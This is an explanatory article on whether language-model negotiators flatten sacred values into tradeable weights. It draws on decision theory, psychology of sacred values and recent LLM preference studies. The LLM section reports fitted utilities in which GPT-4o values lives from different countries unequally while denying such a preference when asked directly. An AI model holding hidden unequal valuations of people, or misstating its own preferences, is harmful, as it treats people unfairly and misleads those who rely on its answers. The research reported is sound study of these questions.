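# Oversimplified moral reasoning in AI negotiators: when language models turn value conflicts into quantities

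## What does it mean to turn a conflict of values into a quantity?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Firms and researchers have begun to use these models in negotiations, either to write offers and replies for one party or to help two parties reach a settlement. Much of what people bargain over is already measured in units such as dollars, days or tonnes of ore, but some of it is not. A value conflict is a disagreement or choice in which honouring one moral value means giving up some of another, and people in such a conflict often believe that no payment could make up for the loss.

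Reducing a conflict of values to weights means treating each value at stake as an amount on a common scale, so that enough of one makes up for the loss of another. Critics suspect language models of doing this where they should not. Chen (2025) concluded in the MIT thesis *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations* that negotiating bots trade ordinary interests very well but struggle to handle beliefs and values without "oversimplifying moral reasoning". The suspicion may be wrong, or right only about some models and some tests.

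### Interests, facts and values

Suppose a company wants to dig a mine under a community's burial ground. The two sides will probably disagree about several things. The community wants quiet nights, but the company wants to run its lorries around the clock. The company's engineers believe blasting will leave the wells clean, and the community's engineers do not. The community also holds that nobody may dig up the dead, while the company regards the burial ground as land like any other.

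The quarrel over lorries is about interests. An interest is something a party wants and will exchange for something else, such as money, time or jobs. Exchange works well because the parties rarely care about everything equally. Suppose the community values quiet nights at 30 points and a promise of local hiring at 10, while the company values night haulage at 10 and the freedom to hire anywhere at 30. If they split both issues down the middle, each side gets 20 points. If the company gives up night haulage and the community gives up the hiring promise, each side gets 30. Negotiators call such a swap logrolling.

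Whether the wells will stay clean is a question of fact. If the company pays the community to drop the point, the payment won't change the quality of the water. The parties can bet on the answer (the company might promise compensation if the wells go bad), but that only divides the risk. Christopher Moore, whose typology of conflicts appears in the University of Western Ontario's *Sources of Conflict*, proposes that parties to a "data conflict" agree on how to collect and assess the data, or ask an outside expert to decide. For value conflicts, he proposes that the parties agree to disagree or look for a goal they share.

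The burial ground is hard to trade for a separate reason. In ordinary bargaining, a party gives up one thing to get another that it wants more. In a dispute over values, the same move would often require the parties to give up part of their belief system, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiating Identity and Values-Based Disputes*. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Negotiation and Dispute Resolution in the Public Sector* (2021) call value disputes "often irreconcilable" on the grounds that trades are not possible.

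Many real disputes mix values with interests that can be traded. In the Program on Negotiation's *How to Negotiate When Values Are at Stake* (2010), Lawrence Susskind describes an employee who objected when his company hung a poster of a gay colleague on his cubicle, and who responded by tacking up Bible verses condemning homosexuality. He also wanted to keep his job, and the company wanted to keep its reputation as a good place to work. The company could therefore hang a different poster from the same campaign in exchange for his posting no more verses. Both sides could agree to this without changing their positions on homosexuality.

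People seem to bargain differently once they see a value at stake. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* describes two preregistered experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, in which a value motive made negotiators more averse to trade-offs than a utility motive did, even though the parties' values were different but not opposed.

### The additive model

A common way to write down what a party wants from a deal with several issues is additive scoring, which rates the deal by giving points to each issue and summing them:

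U = Σ wᵢvᵢ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ measures how well the deal does on issue i, wᵢ is the weight given to that issue, and U is the deal's total score. The party prefers whichever deal has the higher U. Because the totals are numbers, the ranking is always transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), and a computer can search thousands of possible deals for a good one.

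Turning a conflict of values into a quantity relies on the idea that a benefit on one value can compensate for a disadvantage on another. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, describe trade-offs this way. They add that normative theories of decision making, which tell people how they ought to choose, treat every value as open to such trade-offs.

To score the mine for the community, let v₁ be 1 if the ground stays untouched and 0 if the company digs, with a weight of 60. Let v₂ be the payment in millions of dollars, with a weight of 1. Without the mine, the community has 60 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 60 points. With the mine and a payment of m million dollars, it has 60 × 0 + 1 × m = m points. Under this scoring, the community turns down $59 million, is indifferent at $60 million and accepts $61 million.

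Raising the weight on the ground raises its price but does not prevent the trade. At 6,000 points, the ground is still traded for 6,001 million dollars. The break-even price in millions is always w₁/w₂, so any finite weight implies some price, as long as each additional million adds the same number of points.

That condition matters because a modeller can cap the value of money at 50 points, however large the payment. Cash alone then never reaches 60, but a large enough payment plus a school worth 8 points and a clinic worth 5 would total 63. The ground is unsellable only if everything the company could ever offer adds up to less than 60.

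### Two ways to write down a refusal

If a community will not sell for any amount of money, its position needs a different representation, such as a constraint. The negotiator first rules out every deal that disturbs the ground, whether it offers 61 million or 61 billion, and then scores the rest.

Another is lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of a lower value outweighs any loss of a higher one. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. We can write each deal as a pair (ground, money), so that the untouched ground with no payment is (1, 0) and the mine with 61 million is (0, 61). Because 1 is greater than 0 in the first entry, the untouched ground ranks higher, however large the payment for the mine.

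| Offer | Additive scoring | Constraint | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine and $59 million | 59 against 60: refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Mine and $61 million | 61 against 60: sell | refuse | refuse |
| Mine and $61 billion | 61,000 against 60: sell | refuse | refuse |

Constraints and lexical rankings lead to different conclusions when every option does some damage. Suppose a court has already allowed the mine, and the company offers two plans: one disturbs five graves and pays 40 million dollars, and the other disturbs six and pays 400 million. A constraint against any disturbance rules out both plans, so it doesn't help choose between them. Under lexical priority for the graves, the five-grave plan is better, and would still be better if the other paid 400 billion. Some people who sincerely call the ground priceless might balk at that.

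### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

Psychologists use the term "sacred value", or sometimes "protected value", for a value that its holder refuses to exchange for material goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines sacred values by the "infinite or transcendental significance" that a moral community attaches to them. They need not be religious, and the paper's examples include faith in God, racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy.

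Trade-offs then fall into types according to how many sacred values they involve, and Hanselmann and Tanner wrote scenarios for each type:

- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a material good. The president of a village council, after a severe flood, must choose between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square.
- A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. The same president must choose between flood protection and a training project for unemployed adolescents.
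- A routine trade-off sets one material good against another. A parent chooses between a job with 80,000 Swiss francs and 20 days of holiday and a job with 60,000 francs and 30 days.

Selling the burial ground for cash would be a taboo trade-off for the community, and haggling over lorries a routine one.

Hanselmann and Tanner put such choices to students in Zurich. The 83 students in the analysis found taboo choices the easiest, rating them 2.34 on average on a seven-point scale of difficulty, compared with 2.89 for routine choices and 5.25 for tragic ones. Hanselmann and Tanner interpret this as a sign that a rule settles taboo choices before any weighing begins. Additive scoring could also make these choices easy if flood protection outscores new paving by a wide margin, so the difficulty ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

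In the same experiment, the students also rated how far each option involved principles they would not give up. The job with the longer holiday, in the supposedly routine choice, averaged 3.92 out of 7, close to the 4.13 and 4.06 for the options in the tragic choices. Tetlock and colleagues also expected people's politics to affect which trade-offs they found acceptable, with free-market libertarians tolerating contracts for votes or body organs and Marxists taking offence even at many ordinary market deals. A negotiator therefore cannot tell the type of trade-off from the topic, and has to learn from the parties what they hold sacred.

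It is also unclear whether people who claim to give a value infinite weight mean it. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that economists insist taboo trade-offs are unavoidable in a world of scarce resources. On that view, a community that pays one watchman to guard its graves when it could have paid ten has already limited what it will spend on them. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a community's declared policy is an expressed preference, and that its members' actual choices may contradict the infinite weight they proclaim. Even if those choices imply a finite weight, the refusal to trade is still a fact about the negotiation.

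### Values without a common measure

These refusals reflect an older philosophical idea called value pluralism, which the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin did much to spread. It is the view that there are several fundamental values, that they can conflict, and that they do not all reduce to a single master value. If liberty and equality each matter in their own right, there may be no rate for converting a gain in one into a gain in the other.

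Values that share no common measure are incommensurable, though the philosopher Ruth Chang warns that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two. Some writers mean only that there is no exact scale, so one can say which option is better but not by how much. Others mean that the options cannot even be ranked, because neither is better and they are not equally good. Pluralism about values makes either kind of incommensurability more plausible but does not entail it, because two things can be very different in kind and still be comparable.

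Chang argues that some of these hard pairs are comparable. She calls two options "on a par" when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their arts differ too much to call them exactly as creative as each other. Yet composers and sculptors can be compared in creativity, since a bad sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart. One argument for parity is that a small improvement to one option often doesn't settle the choice. Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute all of these cases to vagueness in words like "better".

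Lexical priority differs from incommensurability in Chang's or Berlin's sense because it always ranks the burial ground above money. The philosopher Joseph Raz, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a case that may be closer to what the community feels. A stranger offers someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and the offer causes indignation. Raz denies that companionship is simply worth more than money; if it were, anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. He argues instead that refusing to compare the two is part of being a companion at all. Tetlock and colleagues write that "to compare is to destroy," building on Raz's account.

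If the community holds its burial ground in that spirit, the constraint and the lexical ranking both give the right answer to the 61 million but misstate the reason for it. Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a theory of value, but it is less of a problem for a negotiator, who has to work with the conventions the parties live by.

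### Where the reduction can happen

When a language model sells the burial ground, the conversion into points may have happened in the model's reasoning, in the task somebody gave it, or in how a researcher measured its choices. The later sections cover these cases separately because each has a different remedy.

The community's instructions contain no numbers and explicitly require that the dead stay where they are. If the model still proposes a sale at 80 million dollars, or advises the community to work out its price, the common scale came from the model's reasoning.

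Sometimes the task itself supplies the scale. Suppose the designer of a test gives the model a score sheet with 60 points for leaving the burial ground untouched and 1 point per million dollars, and tells it to collect as many points as it can. A model that sells at $61 million has followed its instructions, since refusing on principle would score one point less. We can learn from the sale how the designer represented the community, but very little about how the model would treat a burial ground without a score.

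Measurement is the least visible of the three. A researcher gives a model hundreds of choices between graves and money, then fits the additive formula to its answers. The fitting procedure assigns the burial ground a weight regardless of how the model reached those answers. If the largest payment in the study is 50 million dollars, a model that follows a flat rule against digging will refuse every time. A weight of 51 million dollars fits those refusals perfectly, and so does a weight of 5 billion, although the model did no weighing. To distinguish the rule from a heavy weight, the researcher would need to offer larger payments or find other evidence of how the model reached its answers.

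## What happens among people when a negotiator puts a price on a sacred value?

Researchers have tested whether people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict would still refuse a deal when the payment was raised. Those who held the disputed land or right sacred grew angrier when the offer improved. Neither giving the value a heavy weight nor following a flat rule against trading it would explain this added anger.

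### Why the offer causes outrage

The psychologist Philip Tetlock traces the anger to the kind of relationship that the offer disturbs. He and his colleagues borrow Alan Fiske's idea that people relate to one another through a few models: sharing within a group, obeying an authority, treating everyone equally, and buying and selling. A trade-off becomes taboo when somebody applies the buying-and-selling model to a relationship based on another model. Parents care for children because families share, and each citizen has one vote because citizens are equals, so an offer to buy a child or a vote shows ignorance of the relationship or contempt for it.

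This account predicts that people will feel moral outrage, which combines anger, harsh judgement of whoever considered the trade and a wish to punish. It also predicts what Tetlock calls moral cleansing, in which people who have merely thought about the trade try to reaffirm the value. In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged nine taboo deals, such as the sale of votes and organs, and five routine ones. The taboo deals scored an average of 4.48 on an index of outrage and the routine deals 2.68, though libertarians showed little outrage at either kind. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to campaign against a fictitious plan to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the taboo deals. They may have felt tainted, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that reading the deals may instead have made the plan look like a more serious threat.

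A second experiment, with 228 participants, is more useful to a negotiator because it varied how long the decision took. A hospital administrator called Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 out of 7 when Robert saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. Other participants read that Robert had one liver and two dying boys, and they were less outraged when he deliberated (3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37). By the logic of the first scenario, a mediator who spends a week working out a price for the burial ground before ruling out a sale might still lose the community's trust.

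How the exchange is described also matters. Tetlock reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once it has been recast as routine or tragic. Suppose Robert had explained that the million dollars would buy equipment to save other children. The sum would be the same, but he would now be weighing lives against other lives. That may be a more honest description of a hospital budget, or it may disguise a sale, and the listener's acceptance does not show which it is.

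### Adding money to a peace deal

The strongest evidence that payment can backfire comes from people with a real stake in the dispute. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving way. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

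The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to judge a peace deal that gave up something many of them held sacred. Another third judged the same deal with a material gain added, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table shows one experiment for each group.

| Participants | The deal (all include two states) | Material gain added | Symbolic concession added |
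|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
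| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material gain reduced opposition among non-absolutist settlers and students, as an economist would expect. But absolutists in all three populations reacted with more anger and disgust and more support for violent resistance. In one experiment with settlers and one with refugees, the gain was a life of peace and prosperity rather than cash.

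The symbolic concession made absolutists less hostile. Among students, it multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518. If half of a group would otherwise have been that angry, about a third would be after the concession. The factor was 0.519 for refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack, and 0.25 for settlers' intense support for violence.

The Palestinians' concession in the settlers' deal, renouncing the right of return, brought no material gain because the deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees. The concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the deals would be carried out peacefully and successfully.

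The experiments have weaknesses. The deals were hypothetical, and participants could report feelings and opinions without consequence. The researchers assigned the deals at random but could not assign absolutism, so absolutists may have differed from non-absolutists in other ways, such as how much they trusted whoever would pay. The article gives odds for the effect of the concession, but it supports the backfire with graphs and one-tailed significance tests and gives no comparable figure for its size. The evidence that the concession affected settlers' general support for violence is also weaker than the evidence for its other effects, with a P value of around 0.06.

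Even so, the backfire is hard to reconcile with additive scoring, a constraint or lexical priority, because under all three a bigger payment for the same mine should never make things worse. A modeller could subtract points whenever money is offered for the burial ground, but the value of the money would then depend on what it was buying, and nobody could score the two issues separately and add them up. The experiments show that making the offer can itself do harm. They don't refute the additive formula as an account of what people would finally choose, because anger at an offer is not quite the same as ranking the deal lower.

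Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe two more cases where larger quantities count for less. They asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Compensation became less acceptable as it rose from ten thousand dinars to a hundred thousand to a million, because a large sum would suggest that the bomber had acted for money. In the surveys of refugees and students, Palestinians who saw political compromise as a violation of sacred values were more willing to delay a bombing to care for a sick father than to save a whole family, father included. Atran and Axelrod explain that caring for a father counts as a duty, while delaying a mission to protect one's family from retaliation counts as cowardice.

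The same researchers report similar results elsewhere. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran lists Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians among the people whose support for violence can rise when someone offers them material incentives to compromise. He says the effect also occurs for values with no religious origin, such as Iran's claim to nuclear capability. These findings come from the same team, so they are not an independent replication.

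### What brain imaging adds

Survey answers cannot show whether people refuse because they follow a rule or because they give the value an enormous weight. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tried to tell these apart with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

They scanned 32 adults who read 62 pairs of opposed statements, one statement at a time. The statements ranged from trivial ("You are a Pepsi drinker") to grave ("You are willing to kill an innocent human being"). The participants then chose the statement in each pair that was true of them. After the scan, they took part in an auction they had not been told about. For each choice, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or they could refuse to sell. Two ten-sided dice then determined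 an offer, and the sale went through if the offer was higher than the price. Because the dice set the payment, participants gained nothing by asking for more than they really wanted, and they risked losing a sale they would have accepted.

Berns and colleagues counted a value as sacred if its holder refused to sell. On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, and most of them either asked for $1 or refused. In the scans from the reading phase, statements that a person later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies link to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they link to retrieving rules. Statements that a person later offered for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex associated with costs and benefits. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, participants attributed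 73.2% of their sacred choices to right and wrong, compared with 27.8% of the others.

Berns and colleagues call this strong evidence that people process sacred values as rules. That seems too confident, because each of these brain regions is involved in several functions. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex has also long been associated with language, and the temporoparietal junction with working out what other people believe. The researchers checked whether the law, the length of the statements or the richness of their meaning could explain the pattern, and found that they did not. This rules out some other explanations but doesn't show that anyone was retrieving a rule. The participants were also only reading during the scans, so the results reveal little about how they would weigh an actual offer.

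The auction is a weak test of sacredness as well. Each participant received the average over all 62 items, so one sale could add at most about $1.61 ($100 ÷ 62) to the final payment. Someone who won't renounce God for $1.61 might do so for a larger sum. Berns and colleagues reply that asking prices became rarer towards $100, so a higher limit would have made little difference. But that pattern comes from people who named a price, and it may not apply to those who refused.

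Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 men in Barcelona who supported the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba. When the men rated their willingness to fight and die for their values, brain regions linked to calculating costs were less active for sacred values than for other values. One of these regions, the inferior frontal gyrus, largely overlaps the ventrolateral area that was more active for sacred values in the earlier study. The two studies used different tasks, so their results may be compatible, but they make it harder to treat activity in that area as a sign that someone is applying a rule. Atran and Jeremy Ginges also worked on both imaging studies, so these are not an independent check on the surveys.

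### Are sacred values bargaining postures?

Atran and Axelrod write that many policy makers share the economists' view that scarcity makes such trade-offs unavoidable, and regard sacred values as only "pseudo-sacred". A party that calls its land priceless may be holding out for a better price. Atran and Axelrod grant that politicians exploit sacred values to gain votes or prestige.

Among the absolutists in the 2007 surveys, absolutism hardened as the offer improved, whereas we would expect it to soften if it were only a posture. Outrage in front of an interviewer could be part of the posture, but that is harder to say of the Lakota Sioux, an impoverished people who have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills. One could still claim that the Sioux are maximising something else, such as their identity as a people. Atran and Axelrod object that any refusal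 can be explained this way after the event, so the explanation predicts nothing.

Studies of whole populations give the sceptic better evidence. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* examined 256 potential peace deals with representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both groups preferred 55 of the deals to the status quo. The most favoured deals offered practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, but they also included access to holy sites for all and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. Apparently both publics can prefer a deal to the status quo even when it involves sacred matters. This is compatible with the backfire effect, because a public can favour a deal overall while a minority is ready to fight it.

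Some people also seem to treat a value as absolute or negotiable depending on how others present the issue. *The Cost of Conviction* summarises studies in which people were less willing to compromise, and more prone to outrage, when an issue was framed in terms of sacred values rather than consequences. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* suggests that such values appeal to people partly because they remove the need to weigh each choice, as when someone who never drinks does not have to decide whether they have had enough.

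A warning about consequences may work best when the consequence is a moral loss. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that warning of a concrete threat to Israel's future democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. Such a warning sets one value against another, much as Tetlock's tragic reframing does.

So a negotiator will meet both people who are bluffing about a sacred value and people who are sincere. A higher offer for the burial ground will expose a bluff, but it may harden the community's refusal if the community is sincere. It seems safer to ask, as the 2007 surveys did, whether any benefit could ever justify giving way, without mentioning sums of money.

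### How mediators handle such disputes

Mediators often try to settle what each side will do and leave open what each side believes, as in Lawrence Susskind's case of the cubicle poster. Truces can work the same way. A Hamas adviser told Atran and Axelrod that his movement could renew a truce with Israel indefinitely without recognising the state. He compared this to the Irish Republican Army's acceptance of a permanent armistice while it still rejected British sovereignty over Northern Ireland. But an agreement on conduct alone depends on each side having reasons to keep it. Many Israelis believed that Hamas would use such a truce to prepare an attack, a fear that the attack of October 2023 can only have strengthened.

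Atran and Axelrod also advise negotiators to acknowledge the other side's identity before discussing money. Their clearest example is West Germany's reparations to Israel. In 1951 Israel badly needed funds, yet it insisted that Germany publicly express contrition before the two countries considered any sum. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the suffering of the Jews in a speech to the German parliament, and reparations followed. In 1995, by contrast, Japan set up a fund for women whom its army had forced into sexual slavery, but stressed that the money came from citizens and not from the state. South Korea and Taiwan rejected the fund because Japan had not clearly accepted moral responsibility.

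Leaders seem to want both symbolic gestures and material concessions. Musa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace deal that denied the right of return, and refused more sharply when the researchers added American aid: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology would matter, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. The researchers asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, about a two-state solution if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said "OK", but also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Ben Gurion Airport out of missile range.

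Other advice concerns the wording of the value. During the Second World War, the United States promised to accept nothing less than Japan's "unconditional surrender", and Japan insisted on keeping its emperor. The Americans made clear that they would graciously allow him to keep his title, so each side could say it had kept its word. A party can also postpone one value for the sake of another, as Abraham Lincoln did when he was willing to delay emancipation to save the Union.

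Atran and Axelrod draw most of this advice from historical cases they selected themselves, and only the symbolic concession is supported by experiments. They also point out that a gesture of respect is easy only when it doesn't offend the values of the side making it. Many French people, for example, see religious dress in the classroom as an affront to equality, which they also hold sacred, so letting Muslim pupils wear headscarves in state schools would be a bigger concession for France than it might seem to an American.

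## Do language models' moral choices follow a set of weights?

If a model turns values into quantities, its choices should show this. Researchers can test for it by asking the model many times which of two wrongs is worse, or which of two people to help. A model with stable weights will trade some of one value for enough of another, at a roughly constant rate across questions. If the model has rigid priorities, one value will decide the choice however much of the others is at stake. If it has no stable structure, its answers will contradict one another or change with the wording of the question.

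### Why a numerical ranking requires transitivity

Suppose a model advising on the mine judges digging up graves to be worse than fouling the wells, and fouling the wells worse than breaking a promise to hire local people. If its judgements are transitive, it must also judge digging up graves worse than breaking the promise. If it judges the opposite, no numbers assigned to the three wrongs can match its judgements, because the number for the graves would have to be both higher and lower than the number for the promise.

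A numerical ranking also requires completeness, which means that for any two options, the model's choices rank one as worse or both as equally bad. If choices among a finite number of options are complete and transitive, a function u exists such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as bad as y.

The money pump is a classic argument that circular preferences are irrational. Suppose the company's current plan would dig up graves, and the model with the circular judgements bargains for the community. It would pay a little to switch to a plan that fouls the wells, then pay again to switch to one that breaks the promise, and pay a third time to return to the original plan. A bargainer who sees the whole sequence in advance can refuse the first swap, so the argument does not prove that everyone with circular preferences will lose money. The argument is more worrying for a negotiator that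 considers offers one at a time.

Lexical priority also produces transitive choices. If a model always puts the graves first, we can still list its plans from best to worst and number them. Circular choices are therefore evidence against both weights and lexical priority, while transitive choices are compatible with either.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The best evidence for weights comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and pooled the results.

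They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that treats the utility of each outcome as a number drawn afresh from a bell curve every time. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about an 84% chance that the model chooses x. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

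The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations could predict the utilities. In the larger models, these predicted utilities matched the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted ones did, which makes it harder to dismiss the ranking as a product of the fitting.

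A consistent ranking could still come from rigid priorities, but the results for gambles are better explained by weights. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. A party that gave the burial ground lexical priority would reject any gamble that added even a tiny risk to it, however large the possible payment, and no finite utilities would reproduce that behaviour. However, the gambles included sums of money and election results, so they are weaker evidence about specifically moral choices.

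The most striking results are exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from country X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose utility equals that of one person from another. If both countries have the same a, a rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

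The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so a flat refusal to trade could only appear as an extremely high exchange rate. The curve often fitted the utilities very well, though the method did not guarantee this. The exchange rates compare lives with lives, so they may reveal a bias about whose life matters more, but they do not show whether a model would assign a monetary value to a sacred place.

### Do the utilities survive a change of prompt?

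The prompt in these experiments leaves it unclear whether the people in the rejected option die. A model could therefore read the two options as pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, rather than decide whom to save. The forced choice also prevents the model from answering that two outcomes are equally good.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added an option to express indifference and found that the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. They also gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the populations of different countries. Because the questions were not choices between lives, the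 results do not show how far a new format would move an exchange rate.

A defender of the exchange rates could reply that a neutral option lets a model give the socially acceptable answer and hide a bias that a forced choice would expose. What a model does would be better evidence than either kind of answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which doing a task would bring about a consequence that the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the work blind and found it no better when the consequence ranked high. The rankings may therefore predict what a model will say it prefers, but not what it will work to bring about.

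An AI negotiator has to estimate what other people want, and those estimates can be inconsistent too. If a model estimates that somebody would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should estimate that they would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. A negotiator that asks a model to price each party's wishes would face the same problem, though the study did not cover moral choices.

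### Ranking seven kinds of wrong

*Utility Engineering* mixed moral questions with questions about parrots and property rights, while *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied only choices between moral wrongs. It used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory about the basic concerns behind people's moral judgements. The principles were authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each one, the study used one-sentence descriptions of violations, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or an American ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

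The researchers used six blocks of seven violations, ordered from the most severe to the least. The seven violations in a block form 21 pairs, and the model had to choose the morally worse situation in each pair. They presented every pair in both orders, so each model answered 12 sets of 21 questions. This gave 60 sets across the five models tested, which were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

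Most studies collect the text that a model writes, which can vary from one attempt to the next. A model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it might produce. Wasson and colleagues told the models to answer "1" or "2" and recorded the probabilities of those two tokens. A single query could show, for example, that a model had a 70% chance of calling the traps worse than the joke.

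Because the answers are probabilities, the researchers needed to decide what counts as transitive. They used three statistical models of choice:

- The weak utility model assumes one fixed ranking, and requires the probability of following it to be at least 0.5 on every pair.
- The high certainty model also assumes one fixed ranking, but requires a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings. The chooser draws one at random each time, and every ranking in the mixture is transitive.

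The mixture may sound like the most lenient test, but it forbids some patterns that the weak utility model allows. Suppose a model always calls x worse than y, and always calls y worse than z, but calls x worse than z only half the time. One order, xyz, satisfies the weak utility model. No mixture can produce these answers, because any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. For any three options, a mixture requires:

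P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The reverse can also happen, since probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 fit a mixture even though the majority choices form a cycle.

| Model | Sets (of 12) that fit one order | Fit one order decisively | Fit a mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
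| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six sets fit a single order, far more than chance would produce, since only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 such questions (0.24%) are transitive. The test is also strict, because a single cycle among the 35 triads fails a set, and 15 of the 24 failing sets had exactly one. Most models seem to have had something close to a ranking in most sets, though only GPT-5.2 often applied one decisively.

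The models' answers often changed when the same two wrongs were presented in the opposite order. Each model answered six blocks, which gives 30 cases for comparison. In 26 of them, swapping the situations changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented one, including 8 where it changed whether the answers fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 repeated its ranking in two of the other four cases, and the remaining two repeated a cycle.

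Some of the changes were small, such as GPT-5.2 swapping sanctity and authority in fifth and sixth place in one block. But in Grok's fourth block, physical care, which had been the worst violation, swapped places with emotional care, which had been the second-least bad. Weights attached to moral values should not change like this, since the wrongs were identical.

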